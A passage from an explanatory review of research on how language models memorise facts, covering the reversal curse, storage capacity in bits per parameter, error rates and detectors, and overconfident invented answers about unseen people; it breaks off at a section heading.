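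These gains are far smaller than the jump from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent on the fictional biographies. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a similar experience in a commercial-scale project, the Alice AI models. The developers began rewriting factual web pages because of Allen-Zhu and Li's results. At first, longer training runs did not produce the gains they expected. When they rewrote a broader collection of pages, the score on one test of factual knowledge rose by about 3 points. The gains are likely smaller in part because large models start from text that already states many facts in several ways.

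### Using a fact that the model can state

A model that can answer direct questions about a fact may still be unable to use it for anything else. In the companion paper, also from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li started with models that had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person and could give nearly everyone's birth date and major. They fine-tuned these models on simple tasks that depend on those facts, such as saying whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. In another task, they gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had the luckier major.

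In some runs the models had to answer immediately. In others, half of the training examples stated the relevant facts, as in "Communications; Music", before giving the answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on new people after fine-tuning with 50,000 people.

| Task | Guessing | Trained to answer immediately | Trained on both kinds, answering immediately | Trained on both kinds, stating the facts first |
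|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

A model can learn the simplest task, sorting the twelve months into odd and even, without stating the month first, but it needs surprisingly many examples. After training on 10,000 people, the model was right only 76 per cent of the time. When it had to compare two majors without writing them down first, it did little better than guessing even after training on 50,000 people. Once it had written down both majors, it compared them almost perfectly.

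The same dependence on writing things out appeared within a single fact. A model that could give a full date, such as October 2, 1996, might still fail when asked only for the year. The biographies always put the month and day before the year, and the model apparently had to write them in that order before it could give the year.

Allen-Zhu and Li saw similar behaviour in GPT-4, one of the strongest models of 2023. They asked it to compare the birth dates of celebrities whose dates it could state 99 per cent of the time. When it answered without first writing down the dates, it was right in 71.1 per cent of comparisons between people born from 1900 to 1950, and in 52.3 per cent for those born from 1900 to 1910. They suggest that GPT-4 had seen fewer examples from the earlier period. But people born in the same decade also have closer birth dates, which may make the comparison harder.

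Wrong answers to such questions are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the underlying facts. A better test is to ask for each fact separately.

### Finding a name from a description

The biographies in bioS always give the name before the attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li asked their models to identify people from their attributes, for example to name the person who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Accuracy was close to zero, even when they asked only for the first name. Training on five varied biographies per person did not help, and neither did mixed training. The models improved only when the researchers moved some attributes before the name in the biographies.

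Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently found the same failure and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some celebrities appeared only with the name first and others only with the description first. Each group had 30 facts, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept its order.

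| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the model had partly learned the reversed facts. Given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set. Adding other celebrities to the training data, with their facts stated in both orders, did not help. Yet a model can easily reverse such a statement when it appears in the prompt, so the failure is not a general inability to infer one form from the other.

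*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation. A model that reads "A is B" from left to right learns to predict B after A, but the sentence doesn't directly train it to predict A after B.

Models show the same asymmetry with facts about real people, although the evidence is less clean. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly named a parent in 79 per cent of requests about 1,000 celebrities. Berglund and colleagues then asked it for the child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs, and it was right for 33 per cent. Web text probably mentions celebrities before their parents more often than the reverse, but the researchers couldn't check GPT-4's training data. They also considered whether GPT-4 did worse on the second task because OpenAI had trained it to withhold information about private individuals. Base models from the Llama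 family, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Can training remove the reversal curse?

Allen-Zhu and Li called the failure a fundamental limitation of models that generate text from left to right. Later work has found several ways to reduce it, most of which train the model to predict the first item from the second. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and this greatly improved answers to reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) changed the training task so that Llama could use words on both sides of a gap, which improved its score on one task by about 70 percentage points.

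Another approach is to give up left-to-right generation. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces LLaDA, a model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, and tests it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o gave the next line correctly 82.7 per cent of the time and the preceding line 34.3 per cent. LLaDA scored 48.8 and 42.4 per cent. Its gap was narrower mostly because it was much worse than GPT-4o at giving the next line, though it was also better at giving the preceding one.

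A model that has overcome the reversal curse may not hold a single fact that it can use in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden words in statements, including statements about the fictional celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment. A 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma correctly answered 45.0 per cent of the reversed questions about them. Accuracy fell to zero when the training never hid the item that the reversed question would ask for. In the model's activations, a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not tell such a pair from two unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored two separate entries, although the researchers note that a linear probe could have missed a more complicated link between them.

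Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, improved a model's answers to reversed questions without training it on reversed facts. They added sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to training statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob". A model with 1 billion parameters then answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. They also proved that the method works in a simplified one-layer model if the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. Their result counts against the view that a left-to-right model must see each fact in both orders. It may still fit Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding, because the added sentences train the model to produce the name "Alice", though not from "Bob".

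Whether a failed reversal counts as misrecall depends on whether the original sentence and its reversal state one fact or two. By the storage test, the model has stored the fact, since it completes the original sentence correctly. But if "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director is Daphne Barrington" are separate facts, the model never stored the second, and any name it gives is closer to an invention.

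### What an outsider sees

When asked where Anya Briar Forger worked, the one-biography model will probably name a company, because fine-tuning has taught it what an answer looks like, but the company will be right only about as often as a guess. The model can still write "Meta Platforms" in the right place when given the start of her biography, though its answer doesn't reveal this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* describes a real case of this kind. GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who her son was, it gave a false answer that suggested it had no information about her.

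Repeating Anya's biography in the training data would probably not correct the answer about her employer, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models had already seen each biography hundreds of times. Adding a version that mentions her employer, Meta, straight after her name would be more likely to help.

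## How many facts can a model store, and how often does it err on those it has seen?

A model can misrecall a fact only if it had the capacity to store it. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured this capacity by training GPT-2-style models from scratch on their fictional biographies and counting how many bits of information about the people each model had stored.

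### Measuring stored knowledge in bits

The count is the amount by which a model's loss falls below the no-knowledge baseline. For a university the baseline is 8.2 bits, so a model with a loss of 0.2 bits has stored the other 8.0. Only the tokens that state a name or a value count. For a corpus of N people:

bits stored = N × (log₂ N₀ − name loss) + N × (log₂ S₀ − attribute loss)

Here N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible profiles, and the losses are averages per person in bits. The first term measures how much the model has learned about which names belong to people in the corpus. Even a perfect model can't predict whom the next biography will describe, so its name loss is log₂ N.

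Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, apart from small terms, a model's parameters must hold at least this many bits to reach those losses. The proof requires randomly generated profiles because a programmer could build any fixed list of facts into the software, and the parameters would then not need to store them.

Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. When trained on each fact 100 times, models stored at most about 1 bit per parameter.

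### How many people fit in a model?

The five independent attributes of a bioS profile, together with one of two pronouns, contain this much information:

log₂ S₀ = log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

A model with 100 million parameters can store about 200 million bits after 1,000 exposures. At that scale, each name adds about 5.4 bits, bringing the total to 53 bits per person, so the model can store about 3.8 million people. Models learned nearly every fact only when the corpus required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, which lowers the number of people to about 3.4 million. With 100 exposures, the number is about 1.8 million.

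By the same arithmetic, describing the 100,000 people behind the previous section's 9.7 per cent score takes about 5.8 million bits, roughly 3 per cent of what the model could hold.

Allen-Zhu and Li also gave these models the question test from their 2023 work. When the biographies varied, the models could extract nearly everything they had stored, although accuracy dropped by a factor of about 1.2 in models at their capacity limit. The models still stored almost 2 bits per parameter when each person had only one fixed biography, but the 2023 results showed that facts stored this way are of little use for answering questions.

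### What uses up the room

The other text in the corpus can matter as much as the number of exposures. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens came from biographies of other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. With 100 exposures to each person of interest, the model stored as little as a twentieth as many bits per parameter about those people as it did without this junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful biographies, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm.

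A model may also store the same fact more than once. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on a table of real companies. Learning a fact in both directions, from company to registration number and back, took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts, which suggests that the model stores a statement and its reversal separately. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes a related conflict between formats. A model trained only on fictional biographies reached 83.8 per cent accuracy on them. When the training data also stated the facts as questions and answers, accuracy on the biographies fell to 18.8 per cent, while accuracy on the questions was close to 100 per cent.

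Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained models' parameters from 16 bits to 8 without losing knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that training with 4-bit arithmetic slows the learning of rare facts in models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

### Is two bits per parameter the right figure?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings of 64 tokens. With 2,048 possible tokens, each string contains exactly 704 bits, and they measured how far a trained model could compress it. Raising the parameters' precision from 16 to 32 bits increased capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The two estimates may be compatible, because random strings have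 no grammar to learn and every token is counted, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentences that their count ignores.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) disputes the linear relationship. After an extensive search for the best training settings, it finds that the largest set of random facts a model can memorise completely grows exponentially with the width of the model's internal vectors. This suggests that earlier experiments partly measured how well training worked rather than how much the network could hold. But a parameter can hold only a limited number of bits, so growth this fast can't continue unless the model also gains parameters elsewhere, for instance from a larger vocabulary.

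These figures are harder to apply to commercial models. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, more than the information in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the room for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, because general patterns take up most of the parameters. Lu and colleagues estimated that storing the 15 billion facts in Wikidata would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. That is about 67 parameters per fact, compared with about 11 for bioS at 100 exposures. The difference probably arises in part because many Wikidata values, such as personal names, contain more information than a choice from a short list.

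Newer models do not seem to store facts more efficiently than older ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models on obscure facts and found no significant improvement over time after controlling for size. It also found that in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicts factual knowledge better than the number in use. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models of this type used 8.8 per cent of their parameters at a time, but whose capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3.

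### Errors on facts that the model has seen

Hron and colleagues measured such errors in models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, trained on the knowledge graph described earlier. Training ran for up to 200 passes on a sample of about 6.5 million triples, up to 20 passes on 65 million, and one or two passes on the whole graph. The researchers tested each model by giving it a subject and a predicate in the training format and letting it complete the object. They counted an answer as wrong if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair.

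The largest model, trained longest on the smallest sample, still erred on about 5 per cent of the facts it had seen. This was at temperature 1, where the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token, the error rate fell to about 1.5 per cent.

The lower rate comes with less variety in the answers. Many pairs have several correct objects, such as a paper's authors, and at temperature 0 the model always names the same one. Hron and colleagues generated 16 answers per pair and found that the model produced fewer of the correct objects at lower temperatures. The 1.5 per cent also understates how many facts are missing, because a model that has stored only one of a paper's five authors is scored as fully correct.

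For a given model size and number of passes, training on more data raised the error rate. With ordinary text, more data usually improves predictions, because text repeats facts and patterns, so part of each new document helps the model predict the rest. The graph has no such repetition, and many triples, such as the name of a song on an album, can't be worked out from the others, so adding data mostly gives the model more to memorise.

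Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculated how errors must grow when a memory is too small for the facts it has to store. If every fact has ten equally likely answers, storing one takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so a memory of 160 bits can hold 48 facts perfectly. If it has to cover 100 facts equally well, even the best possible method gets 27.5 per cent of them wrong. With 500 facts it gets 65.3 per cent wrong, compared with 90 per cent for blind guessing.

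*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that accuracy falls below this limit whenever the training data contains more facts than the model can store, especially if some facts are much more common than others. A 110-million-parameter model trained on a selection from Wikipedia that had fewer facts and repeated them more evenly stored 1.3 times as many facts as it did when trained on the full text. This matched a model ten times its size trained on the full text.

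### Why seen facts needed twenty passes

Hron and colleagues' models needed at least 20 passes to come close to their lowest error rate on seen facts, whereas developers usually train on ordinary text for one or a few passes. However, 20 passes through the graph show the model each fact only 20 times, while a single pass through web text shows it a well-known fact many more times than that. Lu and colleagues found a similar threshold with real company data. Their model memorised almost nothing accurately in fewer than 35 passes and kept improving until about 1,000.

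Low error rates also required large models. The best ones were about ten times larger than a widely used 2022 rule recommends for that amount of data. The rule is meant to minimize average loss for a given amount of computation, not to get every fact right.

The extra passes eventually made the models worse at facts they had not seen, particularly at temperature 0. The best model got nearly half of these right, probably because some real facts can be guessed. In Lu and colleagues' company table, for example, a model can estimate an unseen company's longitude if the company's name includes a region that also appears in the names of companies it has seen, but a song title contains no such clue.

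The 50 per cent figure averages over facts that a model can nearly always guess and facts that it almost never can, so it doesn't measure how often a model invents answers about obscure people. Guessing also affects the results for seen facts, since some of the correct answers may be good guesses about facts the model never stored.

### Are the remaining errors harder to catch?

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise wrong answers. They had each model generate five answers for every subject and predicate pair in its training data, labelled the answers using the graph, and used 90 per cent of them for training. One type of detector took the complete triple as input and classified the object as right or wrong. Another used the model's activations for each token to detect the first wrong token. Retraining a whole copy of the model as a detector worked better than adding a new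 output layer to a frozen copy.

Hron and colleagues found that the detectors did worst on the largest and longest-trained models, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. Flagging more answers raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the area under the curve summarises this trade-off. The detectors' accuracy tended to rise with the size of the model they were checking, but accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. If a model errs 5 per cent of the time, a detector that never flags anything is 95 per cent accurate.

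The researchers conclude that the errors of better models are harder to detect. They describe the area as independent of the model's error rate, but precision does depend on it. Imagine a detector that catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct answers, applied to 10,000 answers from each of two models:

| Model's error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
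| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |

The detector distinguishes wrong answers from right ones equally well in both rows, but its precision halves. Some of the decline that Hron and colleagues found would therefore have occurred even if the larger models' errors were just as easy to recognise. They acknowledge that the imbalance between right and wrong answers strongly affected the detectors, but they did not correct for it. Even so, anyone checking a better model's answers gets more false alarms for each error caught.

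### Failed storage or failed extraction?

Hron and colleagues tested their models in the same format as the training data, so their test measures whether a model has stored a fact. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, the model has probably not stored the fact and has made up its answer.

That describes at most 1.5 of the 5 percentage points of error in the best model. For the rest, the most probable answer was correct, but the software randomly drew another. These errors are closer to misrecall, although the random draw caused them, not the wording of the question.

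Allen-Zhu and Li's figures help explain the difference between large and small models. At 1 bit per parameter, the smallest model had about half a bit for each of the 6.5 million triples, so it could not have stored most of them. The largest had nearly 250 bits per triple, about five times the information in a whole bioS profile. Its remaining errors were therefore probably not due to a general lack of capacity, though it may have needed more exposures to store some facts.

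An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows failures of extraction, which the graph doesn't show because it covers only one wording. They used LoRA to teach existing models made-up facts that each linked a random name to a digit from 0 to 9, then asked about the facts in both familiar and new words. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with the 90 per cent expected from guessing.

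| Facts taught | Direct question | Reworded question | Names never taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.5 | 15.2 | 88.9 |
| 2,048 | 5.2 | 19.6 | 90.1 |
| 8,192 | 33.4 | 57.1 | 89.7 |
| 28,672 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 90.2 |

When taught 512 facts, the model answers nearly all the direct questions correctly, so most of its errors on reworded questions are failures to extract facts it has stored. When taught 28,672, it fails both kinds of question almost as often as it would by guessing, which suggests that it hasn't stored most of the facts. The main reason seems to be limited capacity. In a smaller model taught 8,192 facts, a sixteenfold increase in LoRA's additional parameters cut errors on direct questions from 70.4 to 10.5 per cent. But each fact appeared only 16 to 20 times in training, so longer training might also have helped.

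## What does a model say about a person it has never seen?

A held-out person never appears in training, so a model can be right about them only by luck. Wang and colleagues' model did no better than blind guessing on names it had never been taught, but that score doesn't show whether it spread its probability evenly over the possible answers or put nearly all of it on one. Zucchet and colleagues could tell the difference because they measured loss as well as accuracy. While their 44-million-parameter model trained on 64,000 fictional people, they tested it on 16,000 held-out ones.

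### How knowledge of individuals appears

In the first of three phases of learning, the model picked up general statistics, such as which words introduce a birthplace and how common each city is. This brought its loss on attribute values down to the no-knowledge baseline, at which point it gave every person the same probabilities. When asked to complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", it predicted a city, but Shanghai was no more likely for him than for anyone else.

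The loss then plateaued near the baseline for a long time, and the model's predictions of people's attributes hardly improved. In the third phase the loss finally fell below the baseline, which means the model had begun to link values to particular people. The plateau was shorter when the corpus described fewer people.

Some exposures to a fact therefore contribute less to what a model learns than others. In a 2025 talk about the work, Zucchet and colleagues concluded that a model forgets the data it sees early on, during the plateau. Counting how often a fact appeared in the training text would give those exposures full weight, although the model may have retained almost nothing from them.

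### Why the plateau occurs

The delay has to do with attention, the operation that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, the model computes a set of weights, called an attention pattern, that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. To recall where James Frida Zhu comes from, the model has to combine the three parts of his name through attention, look up what it has stored under that combination, and use attention again to bring the answer to the end of the sentence. Researchers call the parts of the network that do this a recall circuit.

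Before this circuit exists, the model has nothing suitable for training to link to "Shanghai". An update might make "Shanghai" slightly more likely after the name James, but the corpus contains dozens of other people called James, and training on their biographies makes other cities more likely.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation with a technique they call attention patching. They saved copies of a model at different points in its training, then trained a new model from scratch with its attention patterns replaced by those of a saved copy. The new model had to learn the facts, but not which parts of the text to attend to. It learned the facts much sooner with patterns from after the plateau, while patterns from early in training gave no such advantage.

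The new model had stored no facts when it started, so the time saved must come from the attention patterns. This is stronger evidence than the circuit and the knowledge appearing at about the same time. It doesn't rule out that other parts of the network also need the plateau to develop, since those parts could still train while the new model used the borrowed patterns.

### The effect of uneven exposure

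The plateau is also shorter if some people appear much more often than others. These "celebrities" appear often enough for the model to form the recall circuit early, and it can then use the circuit to store facts about everyone else. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, models trained with uneven exposure could recall more facts by the end of training than models trained with equal exposure. A warm-up schedule, which starts with a subset of the people and then adds the rest, worked even better.

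This benefit is limited because, in a training run of fixed length, each extra biography of a celebrity replaces one about somebody else. If the corpus is very uneven, the model sees obscure people too few times.

Celebrities in the training data changed how Allen-Zhu and Li's model stored facts about other people, and how soon Zucchet and colleagues' model began to store individual facts. Web text is also very uneven, and Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this may help large language models learn factual recall faster.

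### Invention arrives with knowledge

During the plateau, the model does about as well on held-out people as on people in the corpus, because it doesn't yet use names to predict attributes. When the plateau ends, the loss on people in the corpus falls below the baseline while the loss on held-out people rises above it, because the model has started to make specific but wrong predictions about people it has never seen.

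A short calculation shows why this rise measures unfounded confidence. Suppose an attribute has K equally common values, and the model gives value v the probability q(v) for a certain held-out person. The person's true value is unrelated to the name, so each value is correct with probability 1/K. The expected loss is:

expected loss = −(1/K) Σ ln q(v) = ln K + D(u‖q)

Here u is the uniform distribution, which gives every value probability 1/K, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q departs from u:

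D(u‖q) = Σ (1/K) ln[(1/K) / q(v)]

The divergence is zero if q is uniform and positive otherwise. The first term, ln K, is the no-knowledge baseline, so the excess over it equals the divergence.

A person's major, for example, has 100 possible values, which gives a baseline of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. If the model puts 90 per cent on Communications and divides the other 10 per cent equally among 99 majors, each of those gets about 0.1 per cent. The model has a 1 per cent chance of being right, with a loss of 0.1, and a 99 per cent chance of being wrong, with a loss of 6.9:

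0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 6.9 ≈ 6.8 nats

The table gives the same calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Probability on one major | Expected loss (nats) | Excess over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.68 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 5.24 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 6.83 | 2.22 |
| 99% | 9.11 | 4.50 |

The model's accuracy is 1 per cent in every row, so accuracy can't be used to detect this kind of error. The loss also measures it unevenly. A model that gives one major a probability of 10 per cent is ten times as confident in it as it should be, but its loss barely rises.

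The excess remains after averaging over many people, because each person's divergence is positive and the divergences can't cancel out. Suppose a model chose a different major for each held-out person, so that its answers as a whole contained every major equally often and appeared to match the overall frequencies. Its average loss would still be 6.8 nats.

The excess doesn't show what form the unfounded confidence takes, though. A model that spreads 99.7 per cent of its probability evenly over 50 majors and leaves 0.3 per cent for the other 50 also has a loss of about 6.8, although it never gives any major more than 2 per cent. Its mistake is almost ruling out half the majors for no reason. To tell whether a model gives confident specific answers, researchers also have to look at the probability of its most likely answer, as Zucchet and colleagues did.

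Training would not have corrected these predictions, because held-out people contribute nothing to the loss. While the model ignored names, its even probabilities were right for held-out people as a side effect. Once it uses names, it will compute a prediction from any name, but training has only corrected its predictions for people in the corpus. Zucchet and colleagues found the same overconfidence when a model learns about new people in fine-tuning, which also damages its existing memories.

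### Recall as a lookup by similarity

Zucchet and colleagues suggest, in an analysis they call preliminary, that an unknown name leads to one answer rather than an even spread because the model recalls facts by similarity. An ordinary database returns nothing if a name isn't in it, but a lookup by similarity always returns a mixture of stored values, with the most weight on those filed under the most similar names.

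*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) gives a general formula for such a memory:

f(x) = Σ vᵢ σ(kᵢ · x)

The query x is a list of numbers that represents the name in the question. Each stored fact i has a value vᵢ and a key kᵢ, which represents the name that fact belongs to. The product kᵢ · x is large when the key and the query are similar, and the function σ determines how much more weight the closest matches get. Keys in language models overlap, so even a query about a familiar person retrieves some values that belong to other people.

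Zucchet, with two other colleagues, later separated the wanted part of the result from the unwanted part. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analysed a simplified model of the last layer of a network. In simplified notation, the scores it produces for a stored item i are:

scores = vᵢ (kᵢ · kᵢ) + Σ vⱼ (kⱼ · kᵢ), summed over all j other than i

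The first term is the signal, the fact the model should recall. The second is interference from everything else it has stored. That analysis concerns only stored items, but the formula suggests that a held-out person would have no signal term, so the scores would consist entirely of interference. This would also explain the timing, because a model that has stored nothing about individuals has nothing that could interfere.

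An invented example shows how this could produce a confident answer. Suppose a model has stored the birthplaces of three men, from Shanghai, Leeds and Lima, and chooses among 200 cities. Each of these three cities scores 10 times the similarity between the name in the question and the name stored with that city. The other 197 cities score zero. The model converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum.

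| Name in the question | Similarity to the man from Shanghai | Similarity to each of the other two | Probability of Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man from Shanghai | 1.0 | 0.1 | 99% |
| An unknown man with a similar name | 0.6 | 0.1 | 67% |
| An unknown man with an unusual name | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |

The model gives the second man somebody else's birthplace, with slightly less confidence than it has for the man who was really born there. If the multiplier were 20 instead of 10, the probability it gives Shanghai for the second man would exceed 99 per cent. A strong preference for the closest match can thus protect stored facts from interference but also increase the model's confidence in its inventions.

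The last row raises a difficulty for the proposal. In the 2026 analysis, keys point in random directions, and interference stays small compared with the signal until the memory is nearly full. The 44-million-parameter model was far from full, since the attributes of its 64,000 people take up about 3.8 million bits and, by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates, a model of this size can hold at least ten times as much. With random keys, a held-out name should therefore have produced weak scores and a nearly even spread. If the lookup account is right, either the names resemble each other much more than random keys would, or later layers amplify weak matches. A strong resemblance is plausible because the held-out names combine the same first names and surnames that appear in the corpus.

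The experiments so far show that the plateau depends on attention patterns, and that the model becomes overconfident about held-out people when it starts to learn about individuals. The idea that the wrong values come from people with similar names is a conjecture.

Models may not store facts as a list of keys and values. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a one-layer model in which each subject's representation blends all of its attributes, and a small network selects the one the question is about. The paper proves that this arrangement can store random facts efficiently, and ordinary training produced the predicted structure. Such a model's answer about an unknown person would depend on how it builds a representation from the parts of the name, not on a comparison with other people's entries, though similar names could still lead to similar answers.

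### Do the invented values come from similar names?

Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the corpus shape the predictions, a question they defer to future work. One could test this by taking a held-out person who shares two of three names with someone in the corpus and checking whether the model gives the held-out person that individual's major more often than 1 time in 100. Research from 2026 offers indirect evidence, which is mixed.

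The results in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) support the lookup account. The form of a new name affected whether learning about it made the model forget facts it already knew. After a model learned that Bergadena, a made-up name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, and even a million new facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting. Names that look alike evidently share some of the model's internal representation, as the lookup account requires. But the errors were about real cities that the model had previously got right, so the results don't show where an answer about an unknown name comes from.

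*Contrastive Projection* (2026) looked for borrowed facts more directly and did not find them. It compared pairs of prompts with the same structure, one about a real person and the other about a made-up person. Given "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the", the model continued with the Tesla coil. Given the matching prompt about Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859, it continued with "first practical electric motor". The method translates a model's internal activations into words and subtracts one prompt's result from the other's. What remained for Tesla included related facts, such as alternating current, while only fragments of the name remained for von Vogelkirche.

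If the model had taken the electric motor from a particular inventor with a similar name, some other fact about that inventor might have appeared as well. The result fits a simpler explanation, in which the model names something that a person born in 1859 might plausibly have invented. However, the method may miss weak contributions from many names at once. The prompts also contain clues of a kind that Zucchet and colleagues deliberately left out of their corpus. A birth year helps narrow down what a person could have invented, but it doesn't help predict a fictional person's major in that corpus. The two kinds of made-up answer may therefore have different origins.

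A model could also invent an answer by blending facts about several people. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) studies memories that settle into one of a set of stable states. When stored facts interfere, such a memory can acquire extra stable states that resemble combinations of the facts but match none of them. A model that worked like this might give a held-out person one individual's birthplace and another's employer, so a search for a single source would fail. The same interference could also spoil the recall of a stored fact. Misrecall and invention would then arise through the same mechanism, though in misrecall the model would have stored the correct fact.

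### What lower confidence can and cannot do

Zucchet and colleagues found that their model was less confident, on average, about people left out of the training corpus than about people in it. A developer could therefore make a system abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. This would prevent some made-up answers while losing relatively few correct ones.

But the two groups can overlap even when their averages differ. If the model is highly confident about even a minority of held-out people, any threshold that removes those inventions will also remove correct answers given with the same confidence. The model's confidence can also be lower than for a well-stored fact and still be far too high. In the example above, the model gave the man with the similar name a 67 per cent chance of coming from Shanghai, when the right figure was 0.5 per cent.

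The comparison also leaves out people whom the model has seen only a few times. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that existing models respond to nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare ones. A threshold strict enough to stop answers about held-out people might therefore also suppress weak but correct memories of obscure ones. Internal activations may help, but a classifier that Suslov trained on them was right only 67 to 69 per cent of the time when predicting whether a question concerned biographies from fine-tuning, excluded biographies or both.

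*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* gives a theoretical reason to doubt that confidence will ever separate the groups completely. It considers a memory that must score each possible statement according to how likely it is to be one of the facts it was given. When there are far more possible statements than facts and memory is limited, the best strategy is to give every fact the same high score, give most other statements a score of zero, and give a fraction q of them the same high score as the facts. Those false statements are then indistinguishable from facts by score alone. The fraction depends on the memory available:

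bits needed per fact = log₂(1/q)

With 10 bits per fact, about 1 false statement in 1,000 gets the high score. But there are 200 statements of the form "she was born in this city" about each held-out woman. If each statement has an independent 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the high score, at least one will get it for about 18 per cent of these women.

Experiments with small transformers roughly matched this prediction. One with 15,145 parameters learned to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. It gave most other strings low scores, but some scored as high as the strings it had learned. When the researchers increased the penalty for failing to recognise a learned string, the model wrongly accepted many more strings it had not learned. The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters on 10,000 random numbers or real ISBNs, the codes that identify books.

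This theory probably doesn't explain Zucchet and colleagues' result, however. Their model had more than enough capacity for its 64,000 people, and at about 59 bits of attributes per person the formula would make q negligible. The string models were also trained on false examples and penalised for accepting them, so their remaining errors reflect limited memory, whereas Zucchet and colleagues' model was never trained on a name for which an even spread was the right answer. A larger model trained in the same way could store more facts but might invent just as much, because it would still have no examples of people it should not recognise.

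## Do facts seen only once predict how much a model invents?

Zucchet and colleagues could measure how their model treated unknown people because they had chosen whom to leave out. The developer of a commercial model has no list of the facts missing from its training text, but can use the text to estimate how much is missing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses that estimate to prove a minimum rate at which certain models generate false statements.

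### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

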